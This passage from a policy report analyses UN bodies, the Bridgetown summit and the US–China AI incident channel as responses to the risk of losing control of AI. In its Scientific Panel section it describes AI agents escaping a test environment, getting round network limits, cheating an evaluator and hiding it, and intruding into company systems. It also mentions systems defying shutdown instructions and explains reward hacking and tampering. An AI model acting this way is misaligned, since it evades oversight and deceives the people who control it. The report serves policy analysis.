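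The panel's idea drew on *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that low-risk AI might need no international rules, while developers of riskier systems would need licences based on common safety standards. The panel added joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI. This would be demanding for states, which would have to pass licensing laws and might have to make their companies move their most valuable research into a shared laboratory.

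Formal climate negotiations began in 1991, and the first protocol with binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. A convention on AGI that moved as slowly would have its first binding limits around 2039, long after the panel thought AGI might arrive. Fear can make governments act faster, as in 1986, when they adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A narrow treaty on reporting AI incidents might be possible that quickly, but a treaty limiting what companies could build would be much harder.

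The panel was most cautious about an AGI agency, asking only for a feasibility study. People usually suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but the panel accepted that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. An agency would need money, expert staff and, above all, permission to enter laboratories. According to Mindplex's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI, warns report*, the Millennium Project's earlier study suggested that global governance might need extraordinary enforcement powers, potentially including military ones. The panel left that out, probably wisely, since few governments would attend a session to create an AI agency with military powers.

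### Would it duplicate the UN's work, and would the great powers come?

The UN was already working on AI when the panel reported. A UN high-level advisory body that included Tallinn had published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and governments had agreed to create the Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. An AGI observatory would overlap with the Scientific Panel unless somebody divided the work clearly. Small countries with few AI experts might reasonably prefer one good body to two.

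The panel replied that the existing efforts dealt mostly with current AI. What Bengio told Glenn about the Scientific Panel in 2026 partly supports this. He said it had no working group on AGI, although one group examined misalignment, and its members worried much more about present harms, inequality and human rights. Resistance to more hypothetical dangers came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry. So the gap exists, but the members may have left it on purpose. Giving the Scientific Panel a group on AGI would cost less than creating an observatory, and Glenn now suggests that too.

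Fair Observer's opinion article *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026) called the Scientific Panel "an abacus" and wanted the AGI panel to lead. It also listed objections to any UN oversight, including that countries with large technology industries fear losing their competitive edge and that companies would largely ignore it. Those objections apply at least as strongly to an agency for AGI. The United States strongly objected even to the Scientific Panel, which can only write reports, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

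Glenn replies in his article for the Club of Rome that a shared fear of nuclear war led enemies to make agreements, and he argues that a shared fear of losing control of AGI could do the same. The comparison has some force, because neither the United States nor China would gain from an AGI that nobody controls. But the nuclear powers were negotiating about weapons whose effects everyone had seen, and leaders who doubt that AGI could escape control have little reason to give up a lead in building it. States could still start a convention without the leading powers, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, but like the Stubb–Støre Call, it would not cover most frontier laboratories.

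### What happened to the recommendations

The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, and expected official briefings within months, according to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). That September, Glenn and Todorova met UNCPGA members in New York and discussed AGI over dinner with Yang's successor, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that "arrangements are being made" to brief member states. The Millennium Project reported that the UNCPGA also adopted a declaration that mentions AGI.

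The former presidents' support did not lead a government to request a special session. In November 2025, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn asked his audience to write to their presidents and foreign ministers. He hoped for a special session, an international agency and national licensing within three years. In March 2026, a group of academics and policy experts sent another open letter, this time to the Assembly's president, the Secretary-General and the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, calling for a session devoted solely to AGI. The Club of Rome published their appeal in *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026).

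In his May 2026 review for the UNCPGA, Glenn listed a request by member states for a special session only as an item "for discussion". Another item read "More Club of Rome letters?" He also proposed that a group of willing countries commission the study of an agency, and that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, help draft model licensing laws. Villalobos was leading the Future of Life Institute's work on a draft treaty.

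There is no public sign that any member state has since tabled a resolution for a special session or a convention on AGI. The Stubb–Støre Call of September 2026 came closest. It called for exploring an international institution, which is much the same as studying whether an agency is feasible, but it was about frontier AI rather than AGI.

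## What have the UN's own bodies done?

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General, told reporters that he would favour an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That October he formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to advise on what the UN should do, and it recommended something more modest than an agency. The UN now has a scientific panel, which has warned governments about losing control of AI, and a forum where they can discuss the warning, but neither can give orders to a government or a company.

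### The agency that the advisers put off

The advisers published their report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The risks listed in its opening pages include bias, surveillance, disinformation, autonomous weapons and AI's energy use, but not AGI. The advisers did warn that nobody understands AI well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", but they were more concerned about who makes the rules. They found that the G7 members had joined all seven of the international AI initiatives they examined, including the Bletchley Declaration, while 118 countries had joined none.

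The advisers mentioned superintelligence later, when they discussed whether the world needs an AI agency. They did not recommend one at that stage, but they thought governments might eventually need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce rules. They suggested three things that might trigger its creation: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain; the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state; and any sign of superintelligence, which they did not see in existing systems.

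The advisers recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a clear threat. They hoped that regular scientific assessments and talks would prevent a surprise. But they did not say who would decide that a trigger had been reached. Experts could argue for years over whether an uncontrollable system was coming.

In the meantime they recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office. Guterres said he fully supported these proposals, according to a United Nations press release.

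### The Compact and the two new bodies

On 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". The compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it does not mention AGI. Governments promised in it to create the panel and the dialogue, but the General Assembly did not adopt the terms for them until 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

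Guterres invited applications for the Scientific Panel and proposed 40 names. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and act in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two members each. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

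The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report for the Dialogue and shorter briefs on new issues. The UN provides staff but does not review or approve the findings, according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies or study military AI, so it cannot assess the claim that AGI would give one country a decisive military advantage. It also cannot force companies to hand over data.

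The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every government, and companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. The advisers wanted it to meet twice a year, but governments agreed to meet once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Participants can compare national rules, describe what has worked and discuss the Panel's findings. The co-chairs then write a summary. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, license a model or send inspectors to a laboratory.

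At a briefing on 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and weaken its ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. This is a sensible reason to separate science from policy, because an American official could more easily dismiss a finding about deceptive AI if the Panel also recommended a licensing system in the same report.

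But Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", which overstated what the Dialogue can do. The Panel must leave policy to the Dialogue, which has no power to make it. A government that wanted to act on the evidence would have to pass a law at home or take a proposal to the Assembly.

### The July report

The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, using data up to May. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to reach broad agreement on the contents. The members may have left out a danger because they disputed it or had no time to study it, so an omission from the report is weaker evidence than an inclusion.

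The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) tracked AI's progress with the same kind of measure as the former presidents' panel, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete, and reported that this length was doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, it would grow from one hour to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 at the faster. The Panel also acknowledged that AI remained unreliable and struggled with complex projects of many steps.

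The Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The Panel concluded that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

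The executive summary gave no probability for such an outcome. In The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Engineers cannot guarantee that a power station will never fail either, but they can usually estimate how often it will from records of past failures, and no comparable record exists for AI. The laboratory results are more informative than the lack of a guarantee, but, like Apollo's, they may depend on situations that encourage misbehaviour.

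The executive summary does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the next chapter, the Panel calls AI "a moving target" and lists both terms among the names people have used for it over time, without defining them there. The Panel described systems that already disobeyed instructions, which it could do without settling whether AGI was near. Even so, it went further on control than Bengio had predicted to Glenn earlier in the year.

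### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named safety as the first of his four priorities and asked countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to a United Nations press release. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives he announced: a pledge on child safety, a network to help countries build AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme for companies to disclose their environmental impact.

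The four initiatives were Guterres's own, not joint decisions by the governments present, and none was mainly about loss of control. L'Orient Today reported that he said he would urge the Assembly to establish the fund, so member states still had to approve it. Under the child safety pledge, companies would have to prove that systems open to children were safe. This would reverse the usual practice, in which a company releases a product and others have to show that it does harm. Governments worried about loss of control could apply the same principle to the most capable models, but Guterres did not propose that in the pledge.

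The meeting did widen participation. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. In 2024, the advisers had found that a similar number of countries took part in none of the major initiatives.

### The brief on losing control

Between May and July, while diplomats were preparing for Geneva, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment. They got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that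 current AI safety measures cannot keep up*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026 as world leaders gathered in New York. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says the evidence came from disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. In the press release, Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

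The Panel distinguishes misalignment from incompetence, in passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever the agent's program passes a set of tests. A weak agent may fail because it does not know the programming language, and more training will help. A stronger one may write a program that recognises the tests and gives the expected answers without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also change the tests so that anything passes, which they call reward tampering. More skill makes the cheating worse, because a more capable agent will find more ways to cheat and hide them better.

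The Panel gave two interpretations of the incident. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the remedy is stronger barriers and better monitoring. The second, which the Panel considered more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. In that case, better barriers will help only until the agents can plan around them.

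Both are probably true. A badly configured network alone is hard to accept as an explanation for the agents' attempts to hide their cheating. But the agents were in training and evaluations for cybersecurity, where the skill being tested is finding a way into a system. An agent trained to schedule hospital appointments might be much less inclined to try. METR also concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, a narrow purpose nothing like a bid for power.

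Whether people lost control depends on the word "reliably", which is also in the Panel's definition of loss of control. OpenAI did stop these agents, so it had some control over them, but that control was hardly reliable. OpenAI says in its technical report that it discovered only on 20 July that the agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had already made the breach public on 16 July.

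The Panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Its announcements of the brief refer to "more capable" agents and do not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The Panel presents measures from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, although Digital Trends reported that it "wants" activity logs, tighter limits on agents' tools, and kill switches. Guterres was free to go further and urged governments to create a new international body to set standards for AI.

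The brief bears directly on the advisers' first trigger from 2024, the prospect of systems that nobody could control. A government could reasonably cite it as a reason to reconsider an agency, but the Panel cannot make that case itself. The Panel published the brief ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, using what the companies and METR had already disclosed. Guterres had called the Panel "the world's early warning system" when he invited applications. To give early warnings, it would need to hear about such incidents before the public does.

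### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the Assembly that September, compared with three in 2017. By then, 32 states and the European Commission supported the Stubb–Støre Call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

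Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty or binding rules. They did not plan a negotiated text either, and military AI was not on the agenda. Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Gill described the framework as a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation.

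Guterres said that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. WAM's (2026) summary of his opening speech and the account in Berliner Zeitung give more detail. He left the hardest questions to governments.

| Part of the framework | What Guterres wants | What governments would have to settle |
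|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assessments that countries can compare, and independent checks of advanced models | Which models count as advanced, and whether a company may refuse |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents across borders, and shared lessons | Who must report, to whom and how quickly |
| Language | Common terms for AI risks | Whether to define AGI, superintelligence or loss of control |
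| Oversight | Independent and credible | Whether to use an existing body or create one |
| National capacity | Help for countries to test AI in local conditions | Who will pay |

Independent oversight is hard to combine with a framework that is not regulation. If companies may refuse an examination, the framework would extend the voluntary testing that Britain and the United States already carry out. Compulsory examinations would require legislation. National laws based on common standards could be enough without a treaty, but only if the United States and China passed them too.

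National capacity varies widely. Gill said that high-income countries had about 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries had only six. The UN's training network has 27 centres in five regions. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to the Global Fund, but the hosts' closing declaration named no donors. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the Panel, said that models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English might therefore miss a fault that affects users in Barbados.

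Mottley had more specific demands. She wanted an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and the right to switch off any system her government bought. A small country could write that right into its contracts, particularly if it negotiated alongside its neighbours. But the switch would not help against an agent that attacked the bank from a data centre abroad. Barbados would then need the foreign government to stop the agent or a foreign court to make the company pay, and both require international cooperation.

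### What would the Assembly have to do?

Guterres can propose a framework, but a member state has to put a draft resolution before the Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states that vote for or against. The UN Charter requires two thirds for important questions, which include the budget and recommendations on international peace and security. If a resolution would create a body that costs money, the Assembly's budget committee must first consider the expense. The cost may be an obstacle, since Guterres complained in July that members do not always pay their contributions in full and on time.

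A resolution could recommend the framework to states, add incident reports to the Panel's work or open negotiations on a treaty. The first two would be quicker. A treaty might take years, though the Assembly can start drafting one without general agreement. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60 to start drafting its treaty on cybercrime, despite opposition from the United States and the European Union. It adopted the text by consensus five years later, and states then had to ratify it.

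Guterres's one-year deadline looks ambitious even for a voluntary framework, because governments took almost that long to agree on the terms of a panel that can only write reports. He leaves office at the end of December 2026. Member states had not chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown, but he said he would advise that person to make control of AI a priority. Berliner Zeitung reported that it was unclear which governments would take up his appeal. Governments will have another opportunity to do so at the Dialogue in New York in 2027, and then at the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that begins that September.

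## Where do the United States and China stand on international control?

The framework Guterres wants would not cover most frontier laboratories unless the United States and China accepted it. On 23 September 2026, an American official told the UN Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI, while China's ambassador supported it. Two days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Neither government has accepted international limits on what its own laboratories may build.

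### The Security Council briefing

Britain held the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting. The researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed members, according to Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. South Korea organised a larger debate in September 2025, where leaders worried mainly about AI in the wrong hands and its military use, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

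France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into company and government systems. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

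The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why the Council should consider a commercial technology. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Council set a good precedent for acting on this in 2004, when it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle make a similar order about models that teach people to build such weapons.

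Loss of control fits the UN Security Council's mandate less neatly, because a system might do great damage without anyone intending it. But the Council has acted on unintended harm before. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security.

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also addressed the Council. They said that no single nation or actor should dominate AI development and asked for international cooperation on its risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Their position conflicted with that of Trump, who had told the General Assembly the day before that whoever won the AI race would win overall.

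A binding Security Council resolution needs at least nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The September meeting was a briefing, where members hear speakers and make statements, and it does not appear to have produced a resolution. A resolution to regulate AI would have had little chance of passing because the American delegate rejected the idea.

### The American case

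That delegate was Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. In 2025 he told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In 2026 he said that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk reported. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not "drift" towards governance.

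Kratsios's best argument was about accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad law, but not an international inspector. However, Congress has imposed no safety duties on AI developers, and Trump has tried to limit the laws that elected state legislatures did pass. Australians also do not vote in American elections, so American lawmakers' accountability to voters gives them little protection from an American company's agent.

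Kratsios also appealed to sovereignty, calling for an open ecosystem "built on sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity", according to Yeni Şafak. But on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days later Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These measures do not formally contradict Kratsios's position, since a government may control its own exports, but a country that needs American chips or companies for its "sovereign infrastructure" will also need American permission.

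The administration's actions on innovation have matched its words more closely. Kratsios called for "permissionless innovation", and the government's tests of frontier models are voluntary. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which complicates Burnham's plans for the group.

### The Chinese case

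China wants the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of global AI governance. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this five days after the Council meeting, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In his July speech, Xi described human control as including "early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

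This position places few constraints on China at present, because the UN's new AI bodies cannot give orders and China could veto any order from the Security Council. China did not join the Stubb–Støre Call, and it founded its own organisation, WAICO, outside the UN system. Letting international experts examine a Chinese frontier model before release would be better evidence of its commitment, but China has not publicly offered to do so.

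Chinese companies have also been less open about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of their agents' intrusions themselves, though sometimes late. In October, an outside team reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Chinese laboratories were afraid of damaging their already weak reputations abroad. If he is right, a UN system for reporting incidents would receive less information from China than Guo's support for the UN suggests.

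"Fairer" may also have a commercial meaning. At an official AI dialogue with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese state radio report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. China would probably want any global system to loosen those restrictions, and the United States would probably refuse.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

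Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who thought such talks would show Washington more of China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want talks even if it expects no agreement.

On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He left export controls on chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That made agreement easier, because neither side had to make concessions on chips in return for warnings.

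The White House announced the result late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Its fact sheet described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry described much the same arrangements but called the technology AI. China's Commerce Ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

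The two governments give different accounts of whether they agreed on the term "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders would use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, and Guo then called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Even if China did accept the term, that would not be evidence that it agreed to negotiate over machines far beyond human ability.

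The more serious gaps concern the channel. Neither Stan nor Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found a definition of an incident. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it might include a stolen model, a market crash or a break-in at a power company. Wu also asked who would sit at each end of the channel. Bessent and He are their countries' lead trade negotiators, and neither would normally be the person to identify a runaway agent.

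Putting AI under the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, officials may cancel an AI meeting to protest a dispute over goods such as soybeans.

### What followed in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

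Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The broader wording would require a person to take part each time an air-defence system chose a target, whereas the narrower one would let AI choose targets once a general had approved the campaign.

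The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Biden and Xi had reached a more precise agreement in November 2024, when both governments said in writing that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

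Trump also announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ reported that he gave no details or date. He had just told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal with one rival. Such a deal could cover most frontier laboratories, though countries such as Australia and Barbados would not help write it.

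It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of one. This is a little surprising, because China's Commerce Ministry announced the September session within days. It also reported farm talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The officials may have met privately or postponed the round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and could announce any result there.

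### How the channel compares with the Cold War hotline

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone. The two governments agreed to set up that link in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. A direct line removed the delay, and written text gave each leader time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

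The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the Arab–Israeli war. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power grid, Washington could use a similar channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

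The 1963 agreement did not define an emergency, so the 2026 channel could still work despite being vague. The United States and the Soviet Union set more specific terms in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, as leaders judge | After events such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | After an "incident", not publicly defined |
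| Duty to warn | None | Immediate | None published |
| Duty to act | None | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | None published |

The last row would be particularly useful for AI, because a warning about an escaped agent helps much more if the sender is also obliged to stop the agent.

The comparison makes the new channel look more effective than it is in one respect. Governments owned their nuclear weapons and usually knew where they were, but companies run most frontier models, and a government cannot report an incident until someone tells it. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and companies have no clear legal duty to provide the incident reports that the Super Intelligence Force demands.

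A channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit included a plan for a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials would need to know in advance whether to call military commanders or trade negotiators if an AI agent broke into a naval base.

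### Why a warning needs less trust than a limit

Suppose AI agents get into the control system of a Chinese power grid, and officials in Beijing think there is a 40% chance that the United States attacked deliberately and a 60% chance that the agents escaped by accident. They also think the United States would warn them 80% of the time after an accident, and would send a false warning 50% of the time after an attack, to delay retaliation. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls only to about 29%.

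If the warning comes with a command that shuts the agents down, the estimate falls to about 8%, because an attacker would provide such a command perhaps only 10% of the time. Chinese engineers can test the command on their own computers, without having to inspect an American laboratory or trust the American government.

But having a channel makes silence look worse. On the same assumptions, the estimate rises from 40% to 75% if no warning arrives. If the American government said nothing because the company had not yet noticed that its agents had escaped, the government would look guiltier than if there were no channel. The channel's safety therefore depends partly on companies reporting quickly to their own government.

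A limit on training is harder to check. If both countries promised not to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, each could gain by cheating while the other complied, and might hide the cheating for months. Each would want to count the other's chips, examine its power records and perhaps put inspectors in its data centres. The inspectors might learn trade secrets or where to sabotage the equipment. Trump has rejected much milder forms of openness. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit.

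Human control of weapons is also hard to verify. A satellite can count missile launchers, but it cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

During the Cold War, governments began with limits they could check from a distance. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The superpowers did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until they signed a treaty in 1987. Checking from a distance might work for the largest AI data centres, which satellites can see, but not for what the computers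 inside them are doing.

Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue next seek agreement on what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a more modest step. Each government could run the same tests on its own companies' models without letting the other into a laboratory. They would probably have to leave out hacking at first, because a rival could learn something about attack from a good hacking test. A test of whether an agent stops when told to would reveal much less.

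## How do AI companies shape this attention?

Few officials have seen inside a frontier laboratory, so much of what governments know about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. The companies also lobby, sell to defence ministries and hire former officials, and some of their leaders pay for election advertising. Filings and published letters document much of this activity, but they rarely show whether it changed anyone's mind. An official who agrees with a company may have already held the same view.

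### Definitions and forecasts

The idea of AGI began outside companies. METR quotes a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security, which covered systems that could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI made AGI a company's mission, and its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test, much like the one Kraus used to explain section 1535. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI and put ChatGPT on the first, "emerging", which covers systems that match unskilled people.

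OpenAI also wrote in the charter that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough. It has never publicly invoked the promise.

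The definition of AGI can also determine who gets paid. The Decoder relays a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to count a technology as AGI only if it could earn early investors about $100 billion. A machine that could do every office job would not have qualified if competition kept its price too low. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

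Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks and can operate laboratory equipment (Anthropic, 2025). It wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page that introduced the submission, Anthropic made the stronger claim that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027.

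OpenAI and Google also varied their wording with the audience, in each case using the term "AGI" with officials but not with the public. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, told the White House that people must have the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI". In the public version of the same sentence, OpenAI replaced "AGI" with "AI as it advances". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, as a reason for the government to secure American leadership, but Google's public summary omits the term. These may be ordinary edits for a general reader.

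Officials have repeated company forecasts, as the European Commission did when it defended Ursula von der Leyen's prediction for 2026. The heads of AI companies are well placed to forecast progress, since they see models months before anyone else. But they also have a financial incentive to say AGI is close, because investors will pay more for a company that seems near it. Anthropic's forecast is at least specific enough to check, and the period it covers has begun.

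### What the companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. The submissions from four leading companies had much in common. The table compares their main requests with the plan that Trump's advisers published in July (text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
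|---|---|---|
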